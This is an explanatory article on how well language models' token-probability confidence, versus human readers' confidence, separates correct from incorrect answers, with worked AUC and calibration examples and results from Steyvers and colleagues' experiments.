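# The discrimination gap between people and language models in telling correct answers from incorrect ones

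## Two judgements of the same answer

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well a language model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones and how well its readers' confidence does. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Many of their answers to factual questions are right, but the wrong ones can read just as smoothly, so anyone who relies on them needs some way of telling which to believe.

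A researcher can use the probabilities a language model computes while producing an answer to score how likely the answer is to be right. A person who reads the answer can also judge whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "discrimination gap" for the difference in quality between these two judgements. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

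In one question from that study, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. What do the two carts have in common immediately afterwards: (A) velocity, (B) kinetic energy, (C) mass or (D) linear momentum? GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, chose velocity. This is correct because the carts now move together, and their different masses give them different kinetic energies and momenta. The probabilities given for this question below are invented for illustration.

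### From token probabilities to a confidence score

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability it gives to a particular next token is called the token probability. Software usually reports its natural logarithm, the log-probability or "logprob", so a logprob of −0.46 means a probability of about 0.63.

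This is a probability about text, and nothing in the definition makes it a probability that a statement is true. A multiple-choice question brings the two close together. The prompt that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) printed in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, the first version of the study, lists the four options and ends with the words "The answer therefore is:" and an opening bracket. The natural next token is a letter, and the probability of each letter shows how the model weighs the options. Some probability leaks away to tokens that are not among the four letters, so the researchers discarded the remainder and rescaled the four to add up to one:

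| Next token | Token probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A (velocity) | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| B (kinetic energy) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C (mass) | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| D (linear momentum) | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| anything else | 0.10 | dropped |

The model's answer is A, the most likely letter, and its confidence in that answer is 0.70. Model confidence is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer being right, and it is usually calculated from token probabilities.

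*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that large models' probabilities matched their success rates well when the prompt displayed lettered options. The letters matter because each is a single token with no paraphrases. Without them, the probability of a correct answer is spread over all the ways of wording it, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

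However, the resulting score only compares velocity with the three other options, and doesn't show whether velocity would look right by itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", so that a model has to judge whether any of the remaining options is correct. Accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU, the large benchmark of exam questions that includes the carts question. The models' probabilities also became less trustworthy, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing the new option.

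Kadavath and colleagues devised P(True) for questions without options. Suppose a user asks what the two carts have in common, and the model replies "velocity". A second prompt repeats the question, gives "velocity" as the proposed answer, and offers two choices, (A) true or (B) false. If the model assigns a probability of 0.76 to the token for "true" and 0.04 to the token for "false", rescaling the pair to sum to 1 yields a P(True) of 0.95. Steyvers and colleagues used this procedure to test a version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on short trivia questions. P(True) can differ from the 0.70 in the lettered version because the model is comparing one answer with its denial instead of with three alternatives.

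P(True) also has weaknesses. Models have more trouble assessing their own answers than answers from elsewhere, perhaps because their own answers lie close to the line between what they would accept and what they would reject. A model also has no explicit way to tell which words in its prompt it wrote itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that when the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. Adding examples helped. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

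Two further scores can be computed without token probabilities. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is ("I'm 70% sure"). According to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), it is often too high and bunched near the top of the scale. Agreement among repeated answers is the share of matching replies when a user asks the model the same question many times. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, liken this to a theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers in their heads agree.

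### What the reader has to go on

Someone who asks a chatbot the carts question normally sees only the text of the reply, not these numbers. Even programmers who build products on the models often cannot get them. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided any, and Google provides them for only the twenty most likely tokens at each step. Posts on the companies' own forums differ slightly from this account. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had still been getting some from GPT-5.1, while the developer who wrote *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* could get none from two recent Google models. With models that anyone can download and run, users can see all the token probabilities.

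Human confidence is a person's estimate of the probability that a model's answer is correct. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw the question and an explanation of the model's answer, then gave their estimate. They never saw the model's score.

The explanation is the only link between the two judgements. After reading off the answer and its probability, the researchers prompted the model again with the question, the options and the chosen answer, and asked for an explanation that included the answer. The prompt left out the probability and gave no instruction about how sure to sound, so an answer that had won with 0.35 led to the same request as one that had won with 0.95. The model's response is the default explanation. For the carts, GPT-3.5 wrote that objects which stick together in a collision move on with a common velocity, appealed to the conservation of momentum, and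 ended "Therefore, the correct answer is [A] Velocity." The explanation contains no hedge, and a reader might well put the chance that the answer is right at 0.90.

Steyvers and colleagues define human confidence as based only on the language the model produced. This is an idealisation, because a reader who remembers school physics can check the carts answer directly, whatever its phrasing. The researchers expected most participants to lack expertise in the subjects tested and so to rely more on the explanation than on prior knowledge, but an estimate of 0.90 may still reflect both.

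### Calibration and discrimination

The model's score for the carts answer is 0.70 and the reader's is 0.90. The answer is right, so the reader came closer, but one answer is almost no evidence of who is the better judge. A reader who gives every answer 0.90 would have done just as well here. Only a long run of answers, some right and some wrong, can show how good a judge is, and a judge can be good in two different ways.

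Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a judge is well calibrated, then of all the answers to which that judge gives 75%, about three quarters are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the differences, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

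ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) the share that is correct. Suppose a reader rates 100 answers. Sixty get an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. The other 40 get an average confidence of 0.50, and 18 of them (45%) are correct. The ECE, which is 0 for perfect calibration, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

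ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a value of 0.11 could come from too much confidence, too little, or a mixture. It also depends on how the answers are binned. Steyvers and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences between their figures may not be meaningful. ECE can also understate the true calibration error. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge this but say they care about the difference between two ECEs, not either value alone. That is reasonable as long as the understatement is about the same size for the model and for people.

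Discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity or resolution, is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a simple example. Imagine a judge who says 60% for every answer, when 60% of the answers are correct. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero. But the carts answer gets 60%, and so does every wrong answer. A user who wanted to act on the correct answers and throw out the wrong ones would have to keep them all or discard them all.

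*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) includes a baseline that marks every answer as correct. The baseline was right for the 81% of answers that were correct, but it gave every answer the same score, so it could not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUC (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A judge can also rank answers perfectly but give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a judge gives 52% to every correct answer and 51% to every incorrect one. If nine in ten answers are correct, these probabilities are far too low, and the ECE is about 0.38. Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Calibrated?* (2026) tested what happens when medical questions mention sexual orientation or religion. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked its answers somewhat better with such mentions than without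 them, but the paper cautions that a model can keep or improve its ranking while its probabilities move further from its actual accuracy.

Poor calibration is often the easier of the two faults to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, gave badly miscalibrated probabilities. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three evaluations. Such an adjustment doesn't require knowing which particular answers are wrong. Similarly, if human readers are always twenty points too confident, someone can subtract twenty points. But if they give 0.90 to the carts answer and 0.90 to a false one, no adjustment to their ratings can distinguish the two answers.

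### The two gaps

The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between model confidence and human confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by comparing the two ECEs. In their abstract, they describe it more loosely as the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's confidence. By that definition, the carts answer alone would show a gap of 0.20. They use the stricter definition in their results, under which a single answer has no gap. In the first version of the paper, they named only the calibration gap in the title and research questions, although they already reported that people also discriminated less well than the models.

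The discrimination gap is the AUC of model confidence minus the AUC of human confidence, both measured on the same model's answers. It is positive when the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than readers' confidence does, and negative when the reverse is true. In all three of the study's comparisons it was positive, between 0.14 and 0.19. Either the calibration gap or the discrimination gap can change without the other. For example, if every reader became ten points more confident about every answer, and none reached the top of the scale, the calibration gap would change but the discrimination gap would not.

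Yona and colleagues instead use "discrimination gap" to mean the difference between how well a model actually separates its own right and wrong answers and perfect separation, with no human reader involved. One gap can shrink while the other grows. If the AUC of a model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.90 while its readers' AUC stayed at 0.59, the model would be closer to perfect separation, but the gap as Steyvers and colleagues define it would grow from 0.19 to 0.31. From here on, the term has Steyvers and colleagues' meaning, the difference between the model and the people who read its answers.

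## How the area under the ROC curve is computed and read

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its confidence in each answer comes from its token probabilities, and a person who has read the explanations rates the same ten answers. The numbers are invented, and both columns are percentages.

| Answer | Correct? | Model confidence | Human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95 | 90 |
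| 2 | yes | 90 | 85 |
| 3 | yes | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | yes | 70 | 95 |
| 5 | yes | 60 | 70 |
| 6 | yes | 40 | 75 |
| 7 | no | 85 | 90 |
| 8 | no | 65 | 80 |
| 9 | no | 50 | 85 |
| 10 | no | 30 | 70 |

Neither judge cleanly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The model gives 85 to answer 7, which is wrong, and only 40 to answer 6, which is right. The person gives no answer less than 70. The AUC summarizes each column in one number.

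### Moving a threshold

Anyone with a confidence score can pick a threshold and accept every answer that scores at least that much. At a threshold of 80, the model's scores let in answers 1, 2, 3 and 7, which is three of the six correct answers and one of the four incorrect ones. Lowering the threshold lets in more of both kinds:

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted (of 6) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 4) |
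|---|---|---|
| above 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 2 | 0 |
| 85 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 3 | 1 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 |
| 65 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

The ROC curve plots these rows as points, with the share of incorrect answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers accepted on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the user accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where the user accepts everything. Each correct answer accepted moves the curve up by a sixth, and each incorrect answer accepted moves it right by a quarter. With perfect scores, the curve would climb to the top before moving right. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the user accepts correct and incorrect answers at about the same rate, so the curve stays near the diagonal.

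The full name, receiver operating characteristic, comes from radar work in the Second World War. Psychologists later adopted the curve, and they call the version that concerns confidence the type 2 ROC curve (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*). A type 1 curve shows how well someone tells two states of the world apart, such as whether a faint signal is present, while a type 2 curve shows how well confidence separates that person's correct judgements from the mistaken ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make the same distinction in machine learning, where "AUC" usually refers to how well a classifier separates positive cases from negative ones. A spam filter's AUC of 0.95 therefore doesn't measure how well its confidence identifies its own mistakes.

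### The area as a count of pairs

The model's curve moves right four times, once for each incorrect answer, and each move adds a column a quarter wide to the area underneath. The height of a column is the share of correct answers already accepted, meaning those that scored higher than the incorrect answer in question. Two correct answers scored above the incorrect one at 85, four above the one at 65, five above the one at 50 and all six above the one at 30. The area is

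¼ × (2/6 + 4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6) = 17/24 ≈ 0.71

The same AUC can be computed without drawing the curve, by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/24, or about 0.71. In the other seven pairs, the incorrect answer at 85 ranks above four correct ones, the one at 65 ranks above two, and the one at 50 ranks above one. The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

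This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, known in a slightly different form as the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, which tests whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the equivalence to radiologists, who were drawing ROC curves without a plain account of what the area meant. They credit Donald Bamber with connecting the area to the Mann–Whitney test, and David Green and John Swets with an earlier result about experiments in which an observer sees two stimuli at once and has to say which one contains a signal. Green and Swets showed that the share of right choices equals the area under the ROC curve.

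An AUC of 0.60 means that a person who saw one correct and one incorrect answer from a model, and picked the one they were more confident in, would pick the correct one 60 times in 100. Researchers don't have to run this side-by-side test, because they can form every pair afterwards from separate ratings of each answer.

Hanley and McNeil worked through a real case in which a radiologist rated 109 patients' brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 patients who had disease with each of the 58 who didn't gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scores one point if the diseased patient's scan had the higher rating and half a point if the ratings were tied. The total was 2,642, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives 0.893. This equals the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points. The proof that the two are equal doesn't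 require the ratings to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

### Ties

The model's ten scores are all different. The person's are not, so the count needs a rule for pairs in which both answers have the same rating. The usual rule gives them half a point:

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(cᵢ, cⱼ)

N₊ is the number of correct answers and N₋ the number of incorrect ones, cᵢ is the confidence in correct answer i, and cⱼ is the confidence in incorrect answer j. S is 1 if cᵢ is larger, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if cᵢ is smaller. The person's incorrect answers have ratings of 90, 85, 80 and 70, which gives:

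| Rating of the correct answer | Incorrect answers rated lower | Incorrect answers rated the same | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 85 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 13 |

The person's AUC is 13/24, or about 0.54, and the discrimination gap in this example is 0.71 − 0.54 = 0.17.

Half a point for a tie matches what a person would score on average by tossing a coin whenever two answers felt equally likely to be right. Half credit also keeps chance performance at 0.5. Without it, a judge who gives every answer the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5.

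If ties score zero, the person in the example drops from 13 points to 11, and the AUC falls from 0.54 to 0.46. The person still ranked 11 pairs correctly and only 9 incorrectly, so the counting rule alone makes the result look worse than guessing. This can happen to any judge who uses only a few round numbers. Finely graded scores, such as token probabilities, hardly ever tie, so the rule barely lowers their AUC.

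On the ROC curve, a tie appears as a slanted segment. When the person's threshold drops to 90, a correct and an incorrect answer enter together, so the curve moves up and right at once. The straight line gives the tie half credit. A step that goes right and then up would give it no credit, and a step that goes up and then right would give it full credit, which would put this person's area at 15/24, or 0.63. In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) follows the computer scientist Tom Fawcett in calling the first step "pessimistic" and the second "optimistic".

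How ties are counted matters most when there are only two ratings. In one of Muschelli's examples, 50 of 85 positive cases and 32 of 84 negative cases have the higher of two scores. Among the 7,140 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the positive case scores higher in 2,600, lower in 1,120 and the same in 3,420. The AUC is 0.364 without credit for ties and 0.604 with half credit. Muschelli ran these data through common statistical packages in R, Python, SAS and Stata. Nearly all returned 0.604, including Stata's `roctab` command. The exception was Stata's `rocreg` command, which returned 0.364.

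Muschelli sees merit in the pessimistic step because a straight line includes combinations of the two shares that no threshold on the actual scores can produce. This is a fair objection when the goal is to choose a threshold. Half credit is better for testing whether confidence carries any information about correctness, because without it the value for an uninformative judge depends on how often the judge repeats a number.

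Papers on language models print both versions of the formula. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes the half point for ties, while *ChainUQ* (2026) and Steyvers and colleagues give the strict version. The printed formula may not be the rule that produced the published numbers, because most software adds the half point whether or not the paper mentions it.

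Verbalized confidence can produce as many ties as human ratings do. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to label the sentiment of film reviews and say how sure it was. It used eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. The researchers then compared five confidence methods on a related measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which measures how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers. The method that counts agreement among four repeated answers ranked first when the points on the curve were joined by straight lines and last when they were joined by steps. The method based on token probabilities scored 0.723 either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe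 steps as the default for the ROC curve too, but Muschelli's tests of the software suggest otherwise.

### What the area leaves out

The AUC depends only on which of the two confidences in each pair is larger, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Suppose the model's confidences all move halfway towards 100, so that 95 becomes 97.5 and 30 becomes 65. Average confidence rises from 66.5% to 83%, although only 60% of the answers are correct. The correct answer still has the higher confidence in the same 17 pairs, so the AUC stays at 0.71.

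Uniform overconfidence therefore doesn't lower the AUC. The person's average rating is 22 points too high, but subtracting 22 points from every rating would leave the AUC at 0.54. This property appeals to psychologists. Fleming and Lau point out that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy can change just because someone gives high ratings more readily, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* lists immunity to this as a key advantage of the area under the type 2 curve.

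Rescaling the confidences can change the AUC if it creates ties. Adding 15 points to each of the model's confidences and capping the results at 100 turns the scores of 95, 90 and 85 into 100. Two correct answers that had ranked above answer 7 now tie with it, and the AUC falls to 16/24, or 0.67. Coarse scales also create ties. If the model could report only "high" for 75 and above and "low" for the rest, its AUC would be 15/24, or 0.63, even with half credit for ties. Hanley and McNeil expected this kind of loss from radiologists, who they thought could use at most five or six rating categories. A smooth curve fitted to the brain-scan ratings had an area of 0.911, compared with 0.893 from the raw count.

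The AUC also doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, because dividing by N₊ × N₋ adjusts for the number of answers of each kind. If each of the four wrong answers appeared nine times, with the same confidence each time, the model's accuracy would fall from 60% to 14%, but the AUC would still be 0.71 (153 of 216 pairs). The AUC is undefined when the answers are all correct or all wrong, because there are no pairs to compare.

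AUCs from easy and hard questions may not be comparable, because harder questions usually change the confidences as well as the number of errors. Fleming and Lau warn that the same person will seem to have better insight on an easy task than on a hard one. In the extreme case, someone guessing between two options is right half the time by luck, and their confidence ratings can't pick out the correct guesses because they had no information that distinguished them from the wrong ones. The same limit applies to a model that is guessing, but not necessarily to a person rating the model's answers, who may know the correct answer.

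The AUC also depends on which answers are paired. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine of the responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUC of 0.9. Within either question, every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't separate correct from incorrect responses to the same question. When Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science problems, token-level certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at identifying the correct responses to a single question.

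In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the model gave one answer to each question, so the discrimination gap is measured on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to different questions. A person or model can therefore achieve a good AUC partly by recognising which questions are hard. This helps someone decide whether to believe an answer, but it is a weaker skill than spotting the flaw in a particular answer.

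### Distance between two distributions

An AUC can also be expressed as a distance. Picture the confidences for correct answers as one bell curve and those for incorrect answers as another, with the same spread σ and with averages μ₁ and μ₀. The distance between them in units of the spread, which statisticians call Cohen's d, is

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Now draw one confidence from each curve and subtract. The difference is also normally distributed, with average μ₁ − μ₀ and spread σ√2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

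AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

| AUC | d | Incorrect answers that score above the average correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 1% |

The rows for 0.60 and 0.75 are close to the values for readers and models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. At 0.60 the two curves lie almost on top of each other, and more than a third of the wrong answers receive higher confidence than the average right answer.

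The same increase in AUC corresponds to a larger increase in d when AUC is already high. An increase from 0.50 to 0.60 raises d by about a third of a standard deviation, while an increase from 0.85 to 0.95 raises it by nearly nine tenths. Discrimination gaps that are equal in AUC can therefore differ in d. A gap of 0.15 in AUC is a difference of 0.60 in d between readers at 0.60 and a model at 0.75, but 1.14 between readers at 0.80 and a model at 0.95.

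Confidence runs only from 0 to 1, so it can't follow a bell curve exactly. Li and Steyvers instead assume that the log-odds of confidence, log(p / (1 − p)), are normally distributed, with equal spread for correct and incorrect answers. Taking log-odds preserves the order, so the AUC is the same on either scale. The assumption may still fail. Fleming and Lau cite work showing that when people judge their own decisions, the distributions for correct and incorrect decisions generally have different spreads and are far from normal. Computing the AUC by counting pairs doesn't require this assumption, but converting it to d does, so d is best read as the AUC expressed in another unit.

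Some researchers label ranges of scores with words. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, follows a statistics textbook in which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 is "excellent" and above 0.9 is "outstanding". These labels don't reflect how serious a mistake would be, so an "acceptable" score may be useless for one task and more than enough for another.

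### Values below 0.5

The AUC, which gives half credit for ties, ranges from 0 to 1. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones. This could happen if a model wrote its most detailed explanations for its mistakes and readers trusted detail. Reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, because it reverses the order of every untied pair.

*Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* recommends taking the larger of the area and one minus the area. That makes sense for a gene, because either low or high activity can mark a disease. But higher confidence is supposed to mean that an answer is more likely to be correct, so ratings that are higher for wrong answers mislead the reader, even if they would be informative when reversed. Flipping values below 0.5 would also inflate the scores of people who guess. Two guessers who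 scored 0.45 and 0.55 by chance would both end up at 0.55, which would raise their average from 0.5 to 0.55.

Most values slightly below 0.5 are probably due to chance. When Merdjanovska and colleagues gave answers random confidences as a baseline, the average AUC over four datasets was 0.482. The AUC of a small set of answers can stray much further, because each answer is in many pairs. If the model in the example had given answer 7 a confidence of 35 instead of 85, four more pairs would have been ranked correctly and its AUC would have been 0.88 instead of 0.71.

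Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, that allows for this overlap between pairs. The standard error is 0.03 for their radiologist's 109 scans and about 0.17 for the model's ten answers. The model's AUC of 0.71 is therefore little more than one standard error above chance, and the gap of 0.17 between the model and the person could easily be luck.

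## The experiments that measured the gap

A gap of 0.17 from one reader and ten answers could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues had 1,036 answers from three models and 4,880 ratings from 122 people. Their Experiment 1 measured the gap with default explanations in three parallel studies, one for each model. In each study, the researchers asked a model questions and computed its confidence in its answers. They then had the model explain the answers and asked people how likely each answer was to be right.

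### The questions and the models' confidence

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The 14,042 questions in its test set cover 57 subjects and range from high-school to professional level. Students collected them from free online sources, including material for graduate admissions and medical licensing exams.

The researchers asked both models all of the questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. The companies' software returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the researchers counted an answer as complete only if those five included all four option letters. They discarded the 8.7% of GPT-3.5's answers that were incomplete. For the rest, they rescaled the four letters' probabilities and took the chosen letter's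 share as the model's confidence, as in the carts example. To check their set-up, they also ran GPT-3.5 with five worked examples in the prompt. It got 71% right, close to the 70% OpenAI had reported.

The researchers chose 350 of these questions for each model, 35 in each of ten subjects. They sorted the questions into four bins by model confidence (0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1) and drew about equally from each, because a random sample would have contained few low-confidence answers. The lowest bin had too few questions to fill its share. It effectively covers only 0.25 to 0.4, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 have separate sets of 350 because the selection depended on each model's own confidence.

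The third study used TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Steyvers and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, though they call it GPT-4o. They left out the background texts that come with TriviaQA, which made the questions harder for the model and more suitable for human participants.

The model answered 5,000 of these questions. Each prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their reference answers, to keep the model's answers short, and the median answer was two words long. The temperature was 0.7, so the model's answers were partly random. Because the questions had no option letters to compare, the researchers used P(True) as the model's confidence.

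Trivia answers are also harder to grade than letters, because a correct answer can differ in wording from the reference. GPT-4o graded all 5,000 by judging whether each answer meant the same as the reference. People also graded the 336 answers that participants would see, and the study used the human grades for those. The two methods agreed on 97% of the 336, so the choice of grader affects only about ten answers.

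The 336 questions cover seven topics, including geography, history and sports, and are spread evenly over four bins of P(True) from 0 to 1. For about half of them, therefore, the model put more probability on "false" than on "true" when prompted to evaluate its own answer.

| Model | Questions used | Model confidence | Correct in the full set | Correct in the questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
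| GPT-3.5 | 350 of 14,042 (MMLU) | Probability of the chosen letter | 63% | 55% |
| PaLM2 | 350 of 14,042 (MMLU) | Probability of the chosen letter | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 336 of 5,000 (TriviaQA) | P(True) | 85% | 63% |

Selecting by confidence left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with noticeably harder questions than the full sets, and it also changed the models' AUCs somewhat.

### What the participants saw and did

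The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to recruit native English speakers living in the United States. There were 41 participants for GPT-3.5, 39 for PaLM2 and 42 for GPT-4o, and the median age in each group was between 32 and 36. Each person rated 40 answers, balanced across the confidence bins, and each answer received about five ratings on average.

For each question, participants read the default explanation, which included the model's answer, and rated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence.

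One of the chemistry questions, which Steyvers and colleagues print in the first version of the paper, shows what a default explanation for a wrong answer could look like. It asks which of four compounds has the wrong name: (A) CaCl₂, calcium chloride; (B) Fe(NO₃)₃, iron(III) nitrate; (C) AlBr₃, aluminum tribromide; or (D) K₂Cr₂O₇, potassium dichromate. The right choice is C, because chemists call that compound aluminum bromide. GPT-3.5 chose B. It explained that the correct name is iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate, and then fluently described what the Roman numeral means. But option B already has iron(III), so the explanation corrects a mistake that isn't there. The explanation gives no hint of doubt to alert someone skimming it, but a reader could catch the error without knowing any chemistry by comparing it with option B.

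In the multiple-choice task, participants rated the model's answer and then chose an answer themselves, using the explanation and whatever they knew. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the trivia task, participants gave only the rating, because the researchers feared that asking them for an answer would lead them to look it up. The researchers also told them not to look up answers. Everyone signed a pledge to complete the study to the best of their ability.

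Participants earned $8 for the multiple-choice task and $5 for the trivia task, at a rate of roughly $12 an hour, which implies sessions of about 40 and 25 minutes. Part of that time went to instructions and a closing survey, so participants had less than a minute for each multiple-choice question, including the second step, and less than 40 seconds for each trivia question.

A further 179 people took part in Experiment 2, in which the researchers modified the explanations to express different degrees of confidence.

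### The baseline results

The researchers computed a separate AUC for each participant from that person's 40 ratings, then averaged the AUCs within each group. Forty ratings are too few to fill the bins used to compute ECE, so for calibration they pooled all the ratings in a group.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AUC | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Human AUC | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
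| **Discrimination gap** | **0.162** | **0.144** | **0.189** |
| Model ECE | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Human ECE | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| **Calibration gap** | **0.160** | **0.137** | **0.024** |

Each gap is one published figure subtracted from another. For GPT-4o's readers, Steyvers and colleagues report an AUC of 0.592 in the text and 0.593 in the supplement, a difference too small to matter.

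Measured from the chance level of 0.5, people achieved between a third and two fifths of what the models' scores achieved.

The AUCs of the three human groups lie within 0.013 of each other, even though the groups consisted of different people reading explanations from different models, and one group judged trivia instead of exam questions. An oddity in one question set is therefore unlikely to explain these results. All three groups were recruited from the same site and did the same rating task, though, and the explanations they read were written without any instruction about how sure to sound.

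Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the AUC of a participant who rates 22 correct and 18 incorrect answers has a standard error of about 0.09, so someone whose true AUC is 0.59 could easily score 0.45 or 0.70. Averaging over 41 people reduces the standard error to about 0.014. GPT-3.5's own AUC, from 350 answers, has a standard error of about 0.026. Together these give the gap a standard error of about 0.03, and the gap of 0.162 is more than five times as large. This calculation understates the uncertainty a little, because participants differ in skill and many of them rated the same answers, but the uncertainty would have to be far larger for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

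The participants' average of 0.589 is about six standard errors above the chance level of 0.5, so they were probably not just guessing. They had some information about which answers were right, but not much.

### Two separate failures

The participants who rated multiple-choice answers were badly calibrated, mainly because they were too confident. In the first version of the paper, Steyvers and colleagues report average ratings of 0.77 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.75 for PaLM2's. Only 55% and 50% of the answers were right, so the ratings were about 22 and 25 points too high. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so this overconfidence accounts for most of the human ECEs of 0.264 and 0.291. The models' confidence on the same questions was also too high, but by less.

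The participants discriminated poorly because they were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Their general overconfidence doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because lowering every rating by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged. On the bell-curve approximation, d was about 0.32 for GPT-3.5's readers and about 0.96 for the model's own confidence.

The trivia study shows the difference between poor calibration and poor discrimination most clearly. It has the largest discrimination gap of the three studies, but the human ECE was only 0.024 above the model's, so someone who looked only at calibration might conclude that people judged GPT-4o's answers about as well as the model did.

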